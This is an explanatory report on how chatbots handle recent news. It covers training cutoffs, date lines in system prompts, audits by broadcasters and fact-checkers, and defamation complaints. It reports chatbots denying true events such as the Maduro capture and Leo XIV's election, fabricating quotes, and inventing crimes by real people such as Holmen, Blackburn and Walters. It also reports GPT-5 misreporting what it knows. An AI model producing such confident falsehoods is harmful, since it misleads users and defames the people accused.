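The researchers tried the system prompt with every year from 1900 to 2250. A model that had seen such a line in training stated the target year exactly in 94.6 percent of trials. Its implied year matched the target in 1.7 percent of trials and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Without that training, the stated year was correct in 50.7 percent of trials and the implied year in 1.4 percent.

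Fine-tuning moved the stated year to within a year of the target in all eight models, but the implied year reached the target in only one. For the targets 1988, 2005, 2008 and 2223, the implied year stayed between 2020 and 2022. The edits for the implied year moved it to within six years of the target in all eight cases, but the model still stated that the year was 2022 or 2023.

I think it is partly right that a date in the prompt changes what a model states about the date and little else. This fits the ChatGPT answer that had the right date and the wrong pope. But the figure of 1.7 percent, about six hits among 351 targets, makes the problem look worse than it is for ordinary users, because nearly all the targets are years no chatbot needs to write from, such as 1900 or 2250. A model's cutoff is usually one to three years before the conversation. The target in the table closest to that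 situation is 2029, and there the system prompt moved both years to exactly 2029.

Larger models gave mixed results. The researchers repeated the prompt test on nine more models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families, the largest with 27 billion weights. The largest Qwen model stated the target year every time, and its implied year matched in 53.3 percent of trials, the best result of any model. A Qwen model a third the size also stated the target year every time, but its implied year matched in only 1.1 percent of trials. All of these are open models, much smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude.

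The verb test is also about grammar, and a model that correctly writes "In 2026 there are" might still name Francis as pope. An appendix to the paper is closer to our question. The researchers asked two OLMo 2 models for the latest holder of each of 18 titles and offices that change hands, including the most recently appointed British prime minister. They counted an answer as current if it was correct as of roughly the 2023 cutoff. The base models gave a current answer to 4 percent of the prompts, a real but older answer to 81 percent, and an invalid answer to the rest. After post-training, the models declined to answer 54 percent of the prompts and gave a current answer to 25 percent.

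Even when the answer didn't depend on news after the cutoff, the model's usual mistake was to give a name that had once been right. Knowing the correct date can at most lead the model to warn that its information may be old or to run a search, since the date doesn't supply the missing name.

### Telling known facts from unknown ones

A model can give the warning at the right moment only if it can tell what it learned in training from what it did not. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this on 2,226 dated facts about the American economy between 1999 and 2026. They were interested in *backtesting*, in which analysts test a model's forecasts by asking it to "predict" past prices. If the model learned those prices in training, the test doesn't show how well it can forecast.

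The facts were monthly economic figures, month-end share prices and interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. Each fact had four multiple-choice prompts. For inflation in June 2023, the first asked for the value and offered 3.0, 3.4, 3.2 and 2.8 percent. The second offered each value twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once with a statement that the model did not know and was guessing. The third presented the same kind of choice as a prediction. The fourth added an instruction to assume that it was May 31, 2023, and to answer as the model would have then.

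A model can often get such questions right by repeating last month's figure. The researchers therefore removed the numbers for which this works and measured knowledge on the remaining 1,340 facts. They also scored the interest-rate questions so that always answering "unchanged" earned no advantage. A model that guessed would score about 27 percent.

| Model | Answers correctly | Claims to know | Correct when it claims not to know | Claims to know in a prediction, before and after a past date is added |
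|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% | 39% → 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% | 37% → 46% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% | 33% → 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 29% | 63% → 0% |

GPT-5 claimed to know far less than it did. On share prices, it was correct 59 percent of the time but claimed to know the answer only 5 percent of the time. For Intel's closing price in January 2021, for example, it selected "I do not know" but guessed 55.51 dollars, which was exactly right. Two small Qwen models made the opposite error, claiming to know about 70 percent of the facts while scoring not much better than chance.

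The last column shows what happened when GPT-5 was told to answer as of a past date. It almost stopped claiming to know the outcomes, but its accuracy fell only from 76 to 75 percent. The parallel with the Stanford study is loose, because this instruction was supposed to hide what the model knew, whereas a chatbot user wants the date to reveal what the model doesn't know. Still, in both cases a line about the date changed what the model said about itself much more than it changed anything else.

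By the researchers' measure, GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, which agrees with the cutoff OpenAI gives. The test included 231 facts from after that point, and GPT-5 said it did not know any of them. It did this for share prices, yet it insisted that Francis was still pope. The form of the question probably matters. Each prompt in the test named a month and offered "I do not know" as an option, while "Who is the pope?" does neither.

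Other models are less exact about where their knowledge ends. Meta gives a cutoff of December 2023 for Llama-3.3-70B, but the model's accuracy fell to chance for the period after mid-2021, though it still claimed knowledge up to early 2023. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that a model's knowledge can also run a few months past its stated cutoff.

Post-training also greatly affects how often a model declines to answer. *LLMLagBench* asked models about events that happened after their knowledge ended. Google's small Gemma 3-4B declined 13 percent of the questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99 percent. Developers can therefore train a model to be cautious about recent events, at least when the questions are plainly about events. The Qian study covers only one country's financial data and took only one reply per prompt, and models may behave differently when they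 write freely.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On January 3, 2026, American forces raided Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of Wired, asked several chatbots about the raid. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and attributed the confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation. Perplexity replied that credible reporting did not support the question's premise, and that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake. Since the raid was only hours old, those two almost certainly searched the web before answering.

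Wired attributed the wrong answers from the other two to the training cutoff and called them "expected behavior". CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), from Columbia University's Tow Center, disagrees. The Tow Center put Wired's question to ChatGPT again on January 5, and this time ChatGPT searched and gave the right answer. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the product had been inconsistent about when to search.

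Searching costs money and makes the user wait, so software decides for each message whether a search is worth it. The companies do not disclose how it decides. Unusually, Perplexity revealed a little when its spokesman told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, the flag meant that the system spent less computing power on the question and may have answered from old information. Perplexity advertises answers from the live web, and a user could not have seen that this question would be treated differently.

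Marcus got a better answer from ChatGPT only a couple of hours after reading about Barrett's attempt. He suspects that OpenAI's staff had patched the problem. That is possible, but the Tow Center's explanation would also account for the better answer without a patch. ChatGPT may not run a search for a question at one moment but may do so the next, especially as more reports appear and more people ask.

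CJR grants that Perplexity's answer was technically accurate because it mentioned late 2025. I think this is too generous, because the date applied only to the statement that Maduro was still president. The answer also said, without a date, that there had been no invasion, which was false. CJR makes a stronger case when it calls the failure to search "a product defect", because the companies advertise search as the fix for outdated training text, and accurate news reports were already online.

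Some caution about the news from Caracas would have been sensible, because fakes were circulating too. PolitiFact found the invisible watermark of Google's image generator in one image of the event, but it also identified genuine photographs of Maduro in American custody. A chatbot that had retrieved PolitiFact's findings could have confirmed the capture and warned the user about the fake image. ChatGPT and Perplexity instead applied their warnings about misinformation to the true report.

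### What the instructions now say

Developers have responded mainly through the system prompt. Willison points out that Anthropic is the only major developer to publish the prompts for its chat apps, so most of what we know concerns Claude. Anthropic had already tried to stop false denials in older prompts. According to PromptLayer's *What we can learn from Anthropic's system prompt updates*, a late 2024 prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet told the model never to describe events as "unverified, rumors, alleged, or inaccurate". That instruction would have ruled out much of what ChatGPT and Perplexity wrote about Venezuela.

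Later instructions tell Claude to look things up rather than admit ignorance. PromptLayer's comparison shows that an earlier prompt told Claude to give its training cutoff date when people asked about current news, while the Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompt tells it to search automatically. The Opus 4.7 prompt, which Willison examined in April 2026, tells Claude to use an available tool, such as search, to find missing information before asking the user for it.

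In *Claude Opus 4.7*, elvec1o posted online an unofficial copy of the live prompt from the same month. This copy goes further by opening with the full date, Friday, April 17, 2026, and putting a section called "search_first" at the top of the rules on behavior. Anthropic has not published this version, so we can't check the copy.

Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a guide for developers who build products on its models, recommends telling Gemini 3 Flash "Remember it is 2026 this year" and that its knowledge cutoff is January 2025. It also recommends turning on Google Search whenever the model may need obscure or recent facts. The line about 2026 is part of an instruction on how to write search queries. This makes sense because a model that treats the year as 2024 might search for news from 2024 and find pages that support its mistake.

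Another Google document, the *Gemini 3 prompting guide*, comes close to describing the denials themselves. It warns that the model may fall back on its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts. Its example is a prompt stating that crabs are fictional and have never existed. A mention of Pope Leo XIV is a similar case for a model trained before May 2025.

Google's remedy is to tell the model to rely only on the text it has been given, and to treat any fact missing from that text as "completely untruthful". That may suit an app that answers questions about one company's manual. In a chatbot that people use for news, it could itself cause false denials, because the model would have to treat a real bishop as made up if the fetched pages didn't mention the bishop.

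## Broadcasters and fact-checkers test chatbots on the news

The best-known study of how often chatbots get the news wrong is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded chatbots' answers in 14 languages.

### What the journalists graded

The project team picked 30 core questions that audiences had asked, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each broadcaster put them to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot in late May and early June 2025. The prompts also asked the chatbots to use the broadcaster's own material. The German broadcaster DW, for example, began each question with "Use DW sources where possible". There were 2,709 answers after the team excluded refusals, failed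 attempts and some answers that nobody had time to grade.

The journalists graded each answer on five criteria:

- **Accuracy:** whether the facts are right and any direct quotes match their source.
- **Sourcing:** whether the pages the chatbot cites support what it claims.
- **Opinion and fact:** whether a reader can tell them apart and see whose opinion it is.
- **Editorialization:** whether the chatbot adds a judgment that is not in the source it cites.
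- **Context:** whether a non-expert gets enough information to understand the answer and not be misled.

A journalist could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know" for each criterion. A significant issue is therefore one journalist's view that a fault was serious. An answer counts toward the headline figure if the journalist chose "significant issues" on at least one criterion.

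By this measure, 45 percent of the answers had a significant issue. Including answers with only "some issues" raises the figure to 81 percent. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31 percent of answers, followed by accuracy at 20 percent and context at 14 percent.

The headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), gives 45 percent as the share of the time that chatbots "misrepresent news content". This overstates the finding, because a correct answer with no link to a source could also count toward the 45 percent. About one answer in five contained a serious factual error or a badly mangled quote, and this accuracy figure is closer to what most readers would understand by a wrong answer.

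Gemini also raised the overall rate, which would be about 34 percent without it. It had a significant issue in 76 percent of its answers, compared with 37 percent for Copilot, 36 percent for ChatGPT and 30 percent for Perplexity. Nearly all of the gap comes from sourcing, where Gemini had significant issues in 72 percent of answers and no other chatbot had them in more than 24 percent. The four had significant accuracy issues at similar rates, between 18 and 22 percent.

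The chatbots did much worse on some subjects than on others. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. The toll had changed from day to day, and the chatbots mixed articles from different dates.

Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quote, 12 percent had significant issues with it. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity made up two quotes and changed the wording of a third, from the union leader Sharon Graham, while keeping it in quotation marks. ChatGPT attributed the Ukrainian economy minister's words to President Volodymyr Zelensky, although the page it cited attributed them correctly.

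The BBC had run a smaller test of the same four products in December 2024. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 percent of 362 answers in that test to 37 percent of 237 in the later one. The improvement is probably real, especially since the BBC used paid versions of three of the products the first time and free ones the second. It is less clear that the chatbots became more accurate. Significant accuracy issues fell only from 31 to 25 percent, which could be chance in samples of this size. Gemini accounts for much of that change, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy.

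### Three wrong answers to "Who is the Pope?"

Between May 28 and May 30, 2025, about three weeks after Leo XIV was elected, three of the chatbots named Francis as pope in their answers to broadcasters, each making the error in a different way.

ChatGPT, answering the Finnish broadcaster Yle in Swedish, cited a page on Yle's website and, for the date of Francis's election, the Wikipedia article about Yle. That article was no help in identifying the pope. The prompt had asked for Yle sources, so the search probably matched the word "Yle" and missed the subject of the question. With no useful text to work from, the model gave the name it had learned in training and attached the link anyway. Yle's journalists called such links "ceremonial citations".

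Copilot had a much better source but still told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that the current pope was Francis, and then that "He died on April 21, 2025". It cited the Dutch Wikipedia article on Francis for both statements. The article gave the date of death, so a person who read it would have known that the first statement was false. The model had probably combined the name it learned in training with a fact from the page, without checking whether the two statements could both be true.

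Gemini also named Francis as pope in its answer to NOS, but cited no sources. It advised the user to look on the NOS website for articles about "Pope Francis". Gemini most likely never ran a search, so it made the same error a chatbot with no web access would make.

Search can also turn up a page that was accurate when written but is now out of date. Copilot's answer to a BBC question described a bird flu vaccine trial as "underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006. When the Italian broadcaster Rai asked what NATO does, Copilot's answer relied on an article from 2014 and a video from 2022.

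These examples don't show which failure is the most common. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a later Stanford HAI study, gives some idea. Researchers wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC stories in six regional services and put them to six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. The best three answered between 93.7 and 95.6 percent correctly.

The researchers then had three language models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39 percent, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material. In another 33 percent, it had relied on a page about the same subject that gave different facts. A chatbot was asked, for example, what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7 percent, but the chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10 to 12 percent, and answered 10. Accuracy on the Hindi questions averaged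 79 percent, compared with about 90 percent for the other five services.

When a chatbot found the right article, it nearly always picked the right answer, so mistakes like Copilot's with the Wikipedia page may be fairly rare in newer systems. But multiple choice makes it easier to answer from a page, because the correct answer is among the options. When the researchers asked for free-form answers, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percent.

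Links to sources only partly protect readers from errors. WashU (2026), a report from Washington University in St. Louis, describes an audit of the AI Overviews that Google places above its search results. The researchers ran 55,393 searches in March and April 2026, broke the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages cited. The cited pages failed to support or contradicted about 11 percent of the claims. The cited sites were on average more credible than those on the ordinary first page of results, so bad sources were not the main problem.

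### Chatbots that almost never decline

One of the core questions was "Why were NASA astronauts stuck in space?" Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams had gone to the International Space Station for eight days and stayed for more than nine months because their spacecraft malfunctioned. Gemini told Yle that astronauts "have not been stuck in space" and that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. It gave the Portuguese broadcaster RTP a similar answer, which listed possible reasons for the user's "confusion" and cited no sources.

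This resembles the denials of Leo XIV, but a training cutoff explains this one less well. The astronauts' long stay was over by June 2025, so it must have begun by September 2024 at the latest and been in the news for months. The error was partly about tense, because Gemini told RTP that no astronauts were *currently* stranded, which was true in June 2025, and treated the question about the past as a mistake. The denial was unusual for this question, since only 16 percent of the answers to it had a significant issue other than sourcing.

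When the Georgian public broadcaster asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it found nothing about this on the broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. The site had not covered the story. ChatGPT made the same mistake when it treated the lack of any record of Leo as proof that he did not exist.

In all these cases the chatbot could have answered that it had found nothing, but chatbots rarely do this now. Across all 3,113 questions, including extra ones on local subjects, the broadcasters received 17 refusals, or 0.5 percent. In the first BBC test, chatbots refused 3 percent of questions, and Gemini gave 12 of the 13 refusals.

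NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, found a much larger change. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots declined to answer 31 percent of NewsGuard's questions about false news stories in August 2024 and none a year later. The share of answers that repeated the false story rose from 18 to 35 percent in that time. NewsGuard links both changes to web search, which lets a chatbot find something to say on almost any subject.

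The share of answers that neither declined nor repeated the falsehood also rose, from 51 to 65 percent. So when the chatbots stopped declining to answer, they gave more good answers as well as more bad ones. Whether that is a fair trade depends on what users do next. They will look elsewhere if they get no answer, but may not if they get a confident false one.

Chatbots still need to challenge users who get facts wrong. In part of the Stanford test, the researchers put one small falsehood, such as a wrong attribution, into each question. Four leading models that had scored between 88 and 96 percent on the ordinary questions scored between 19 and 70 percent on these, with GPT-5 the lowest and Grok 4, from Musk's company xAI, the highest. Models often flagged the falsehood but still answered incorrectly. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, flagged 80 percent of the false premises but gave the right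 answer only 55 percent of the time.

### How much the EBU figures can bear

Few people name a broadcaster when they ask about an earthquake, and doing so seems to have affected Gemini's answers considerably. In 54 percent of them, an attribution to an outlet was wrong or unverifiable, such as "according to CBC News" above a list of links to other sites. No other chatbot had this problem in more than 4 percent of answers. The EBU and BBC acknowledge that the wording of the prompts may be the cause. If so, Gemini's 76 percent and the overall 45 percent both overstate the problem for ordinary users. The accuracy figure is probably less affected, because Gemini was about as accurate as the others.

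A chatbot may also be unable to use the pages the prompt asks for. The BBC tells AI companies not to copy its website and has threatened legal action against some that do. In the Stanford test, Grok 4 linked to the BBC in 28.5 percent of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none. Stanford HAI attributes the difference at least partly to which companies respect the BBC's rules. A prompt that asks for BBC sources would put companies that follow those rules at a disadvantage.

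The graders had the knowledge and the motive to be strict. A journalist at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE noticed that ChatGPT described the French politician Jordan Bardella as lacking "experience" where the source had "preparation", and considered this "a very relevant nuance". Most outsiders would have missed the difference, and some would have thought it unimportant. But the broadcasters also compete with chatbots for readers, and the report calls on regulators to act. CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part, is suing OpenAI over copyright. These interests don't make the grades wrong, but it would be reassuring if people with no stake in the result had graded a sample of the same answers.

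After the first BBC test, The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study* suggested using independent reviewers and counting how often people make similar mistakes. The second round again used the broadcasters' own journalists as reviewers and graded only chatbots. Without a human comparison, it is hard to tell how a 20 percent rate of serious accuracy problems compares with the rate in, for example, junior reporters' hurried summaries.

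The results are also getting old. The free ChatGPT then ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI and Google have each released several generations of models since. In October 2025 the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no repeat seems to have appeared. At a United Nations event in Geneva in July 2026, the EBU called for stricter rules for AI companies, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures.

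### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has since tested newer models. It asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. Its staff graded the answers by hand on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes the results as mixed. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. The most common weaknesses included old information presented as current and rules for one part of the United Kingdom presented as if they applied to all of it.

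Full Fact repeated its questions, so it could see answers change from one day to the next. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* ("Five AI chatbots put to an accuracy test"), a Turkish news report, gives several examples, including a question about when England last won a major football trophy. Some models correctly answered 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but on other days answered 2022.

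On September 15, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. This is the same kind of error as the one about Pope Francis more than a year earlier.

Gemini made a less familiar kind of error when Full Fact asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. On August 4, it answered 12,210. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had taken the total up to August 1, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. The subtraction is correct, but the result includes the people who arrived on August 1. Anyone checking the figure would have had trouble finding a source for it, because Gemini had calculated it.

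### Thirty-nine errors before and after a fact-check

In a separate trial, Full Fact tested chatbots on claims that were still spreading. From February 2026, its reporters asked several models a neutral question about each claim just before publishing their own article on it, and again afterwards. In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months.

Full Fact lists 39 errors, 33 from before its articles appeared and 6 from afterwards. An error shared by several models counts once, as when four models gave the wrong date for the same video of a march in London. Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate. Of the 33 earlier errors, 27 concern an image or a video, such as a fake photograph of a broken airplane window that ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model treated as real.

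Grok correctly answered that Starmer had not banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from Britain, but attributed to him a remark about the country's "moral compass" that Mamdani had never made. After Full Fact published its article, Grok's answer no longer included the invented remark, but it made the false claim that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

OpenAI and Google both objected to the method. Full Fact used the API, an interface for software developers, rather than the apps that most people use. Two of its three Gemini models were from an older generation. OpenAI also pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the pictures themselves. This objection is fair, and one of the errors seems to support it. When asked about a fake picture of a political rally in Wigan, one Gemini model described "the back of a bus" and ChatGPT described a car boot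 sale, so they may never have received the picture. If so, they should have responded that they couldn't see it instead of describing one.

Google added that its website handled the same claims correctly when the company tried them. By then Full Fact had contacted Google about the errors and published its articles, which a search could find, so the retest can't show how the website would have answered on the first day.

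### Forum AI and its automated grader

In May 2026 a startup called Forum AI published the worst results for chatbots so far. It put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and for Grok the figure was almost 52 percent. Ninety percent of the election answers contained a factual error, showed bias or relied on poorly chosen sources.

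No person could check so many answers quickly, and Forum AI graded them with its own AI model, built with advice from specialists in foreign affairs and geopolitics. Such a grader can make the same mistakes as the chatbots. If its information about a candidate is out of date, it will mark a correct answer as wrong, and the error will go unnoticed unless a person checks the grades. Anthropic responded by asking to see the underlying data, which would be the natural way to settle the matter. Until outsiders have compared a sample of the grades with the answers, the 36 percent figure is much less well supported than the 20 percent from the EBU's journalists.

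Forum AI also claims that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors. This may be because a long, well-sourced answer makes more claims than a short one, so it has more chances to get one wrong.

### Chatbots against search engines

All these tests compare chatbots with a perfect answer. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard compared them with search engines, which people would otherwise use. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines.

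The chatbots clearly debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. The question has the same form as the one about the NASA astronauts, and in this case the chatbots were right to challenge the user.

The chatbots completely failed to challenge the story in 12 of 180 answers (7 percent), compared with 18 of 120 cases (15 percent) for the search engines. These counts come from *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), a trade article that an AI system drafted and Abu-Fadel edited.

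NPR graded both the search results and the chatbots leniently. A page of search results passed if a single relevant link did not repeat the falsehood, and a chatbot passed if any part of its answer was sound. Meta's chatbot, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and the answer included no doubts about the story until the sixth paragraph. If mixed answers like this one are counted as failures, the chatbots' failure rate rises from 7 percent to about 25 percent.

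One of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, and a reader deciding between ChatGPT and Google would want to see the results without it. The test also used only 15 stories, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the difference. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links below them, so the test doesn't show that AI answers are better in general.

Still, a chatbot can be useful when it gives people reasons to doubt a source, and a list of links can mislead them too. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT's answer included a warning that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. Such answers may depend on the language of the question. When NewsGuard asked DeepSeek in Mandarin about the same petition, the chatbot repeated the false number and cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

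Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he usually gets a better answer by asking a chatbot to go back to the evidence and summarize it. This request directs the chatbot to the sources, unlike "are you sure?"

### Why the rates differ so much

With results from 4 to 90 percent, it is tempting to ask which test is right. They measured different things:

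| Test | Questions | Who graded | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | Audience questions, with a request for one outlet's material | Journalists at that outlet | A significant issue on any of five criteria | 45% of answers |
| Stanford HAI | Details from that day's BBC stories | Comparison with the correct option | The wrong option | 4–6% for the best three chatbots |
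| Forum AI | Elections | Its own AI model | At least one factual error | 36% of answers |
| NPR | False stories from three governments | NPR, using NewsGuard's fact-checks | No challenge to the story at all | 7% of answers |
| WashU | Trending Google searches | Comparison with the cited pages | A claim that those pages don't support | 11% of claims |

The last row counts claims and the others count answers, which makes a bigger difference than it may seem. If each claim has the probability p of being faulty, and an answer contains n claims that fail independently, then:

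P(at least one faulty claim) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Google showed an overview for 13.7 percent of the Washington University searches, or about 7,600 times, so an average overview contained about 13 claims. If each claim had an 11 percent chance of being faulty, independent of the others, 78 percent of overviews would contain at least one faulty claim. The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers. Still, the researchers could have reported a much higher error rate from the same grades by counting overviews instead of claims.

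The age of a story also affects the result. Full Fact asked its questions just before it published a correction, when a search would find little except the false claim. Most of NPR's stories had been around for weeks or months. Abu-Fadel cites a study by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues in which models rejected 93 percent of the false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76 percent of the rest. The difference between Full Fact's and NPR's results may therefore reflect the age of the stories rather than a difference in the chatbots.

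Repeating an old test would only partly solve the problem, because companies fix the answers that testers show them. After NPR shared its results, Microsoft's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for the questions it had failed, and Google updated some of its answers. A second test with the same 30 questions would produce better results even if the products were no more reliable on other questions.

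## Real people accused of crimes they did not commit

When a chatbot falsely says that someone committed a crime, it can mislead the person who asked, as any wrong answer can, and also harm the person accused, who may never learn of it. Several people accused in this way have complained to a regulator, a company or a court. Their complaints describe what someone asked, what the product answered and what happened next in much more detail than most published screenshots do.

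### A father in Trondheim

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian with no public role who has never been accused of a crime. When he asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and had tried to murder the third. The answer placed the deaths in a pond near the family's home in Trondheim in December 2020 and gave his sentence as 21 years in prison. The Vienna privacy organization noyb (2025) reproduced the answer in a complaint to Datatilsynet, Norway's data-protection authority.

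Some of the details were right. Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and noyb calls the real age gap between them "eerily similar" to the one in the story. ChatGPT could have produced Trondheim by chance, since it is one of Norway's largest cities, but chance is a harder explanation for all the matches together. The model's training data may have included text about the family. The true details made the false ones more dangerous, because a neighbor who knew that Holmen had three sons would have concluded that the story was about him.

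noyb searched newspaper archives and found no real case behind the story, according to Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*. ChatGPT therefore seems to have invented the crime rather than confused Holmen with a real murderer. The question may have helped. Most text that explains who somebody is concerns people with some claim to fame, and when the news introduces a person nobody had heard of, the reason is often a crime. A model with almost nothing on Holmen could still write a very typical article of that kind.

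Holmen was apparently the only person who saw the answer, but he was afraid it would reach people who didn't know it was false. He said in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* that some people think "there is no smoke without fire". When he complained to OpenAI, he got what noyb calls a template reply. OpenAI has since added web search to ChatGPT, which noyb concedes may make the same answer less likely.

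### A senator and a model for developers

At a Senate hearing on October 29, 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, told a Google executive that the company's Gemma had made up a child-rape accusation against the conservative activist Robby Starbuck and had claimed that she defended him. Gemma is a family of small models whose weights anyone can download. Blackburn then learned that someone had asked Gemma, "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" She has been in the news for decades, so a shortage of text about her can't fully explain what Gemma wrote.

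Blackburn (2025) quoted Gemma's answer in a letter to Google's chief executive the next day. According to the answer, a state trooper had accused her of pressuring him to get her prescription drugs, and of non-consensual acts, during her 1987 campaign for the Tennessee State Senate. Blackburn ran for that office in 1998, not 1987, and the trooper does not exist. The answer also included links to news articles, but they led to error pages and unrelated stories. Clicking on them was enough to show that the accusation was invented, and there is no sign that anyone believed it.

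WTMA reported that Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website for trying out its models, on the evening after the letter. Google said it did so because non-developers had been asking factual questions of a model meant for developers, according to Outlook Business' *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio*. Developers could still build Gemma into their own products.

A week later, Google vice president Karan Bhatia replied to Blackburn in writing. Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025) quotes him as calling the errors "technical issues common to large-language models". He argued that small models like Gemma are not designed as factual assistants, and that problems arise when users enter "a misleading premise". He also rejected her charge that Google's models are biased against conservatives, and suggested she try other names in the question and compare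 the answers.

The argument about the premise is weak because the question asked whether an accusation existed, and "no" would have been a good answer. The argument about bias is better. Blackburn's two examples both concern conservatives, but they can't show that Gemma invents fewer scandals about other politicians. Someone could settle this in an afternoon by asking Gemma the same question about a hundred politicians from each party and counting the invented scandals.

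In a second letter, published in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), Blackburn pointed out that Gemini did not invent a crime when asked the same question. She took this as proof that Google knew how to prevent such answers, but one question put to a different model three weeks after a public row can't prove that. Her other objection is harder to answer. She wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma (the figure probably counts downloads rather than people), and Google can't correct copies that run on other companies' computers.

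### The link that ChatGPT could not open

On May 3, 2023, a friend of the radio host Mark Walters asked ChatGPT to summarize a new lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against Washington State's attorney general. The friend, Frederick Riehl, edits a website about gun rights. He sat on the foundation's board and already had its press release and the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs the next steps from the chat logs and Riehl's testimony.

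Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarized them correctly. He then opened a new conversation, pasted in only the complaint's web address, and asked for a list of the accusations. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links and, as AEI notes, warned that it had no information about the period in question. After Riehl made more attempts, it produced a summary that named Walters as the defendant and accused him of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money.

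In two conversations on the same day, ChatGPT described the lawsuit correctly when it had the text and incorrectly when it had only the web address. The address included the foundation's initials, the year and month, and the word "Complaint", which suggested a recent lawsuit connected to the foundation but didn't show who had sued whom. Walters was a semi-official spokesman for the foundation, so the model's training text had probably linked the two names. The lawsuit and the foundation's part in it were real, but the model made up the rest.

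Riehl had seen ChatGPT give "flat-out fictional" answers before. He compared the summary with the real complaint and knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog. He did not publish the accusation. He and Walters later tried to get the same answer and couldn't, which is common when a model picks each token partly at random. A victim may therefore be unable to show anyone the error unless somebody saved the conversation.

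Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia without first asking it for a correction. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

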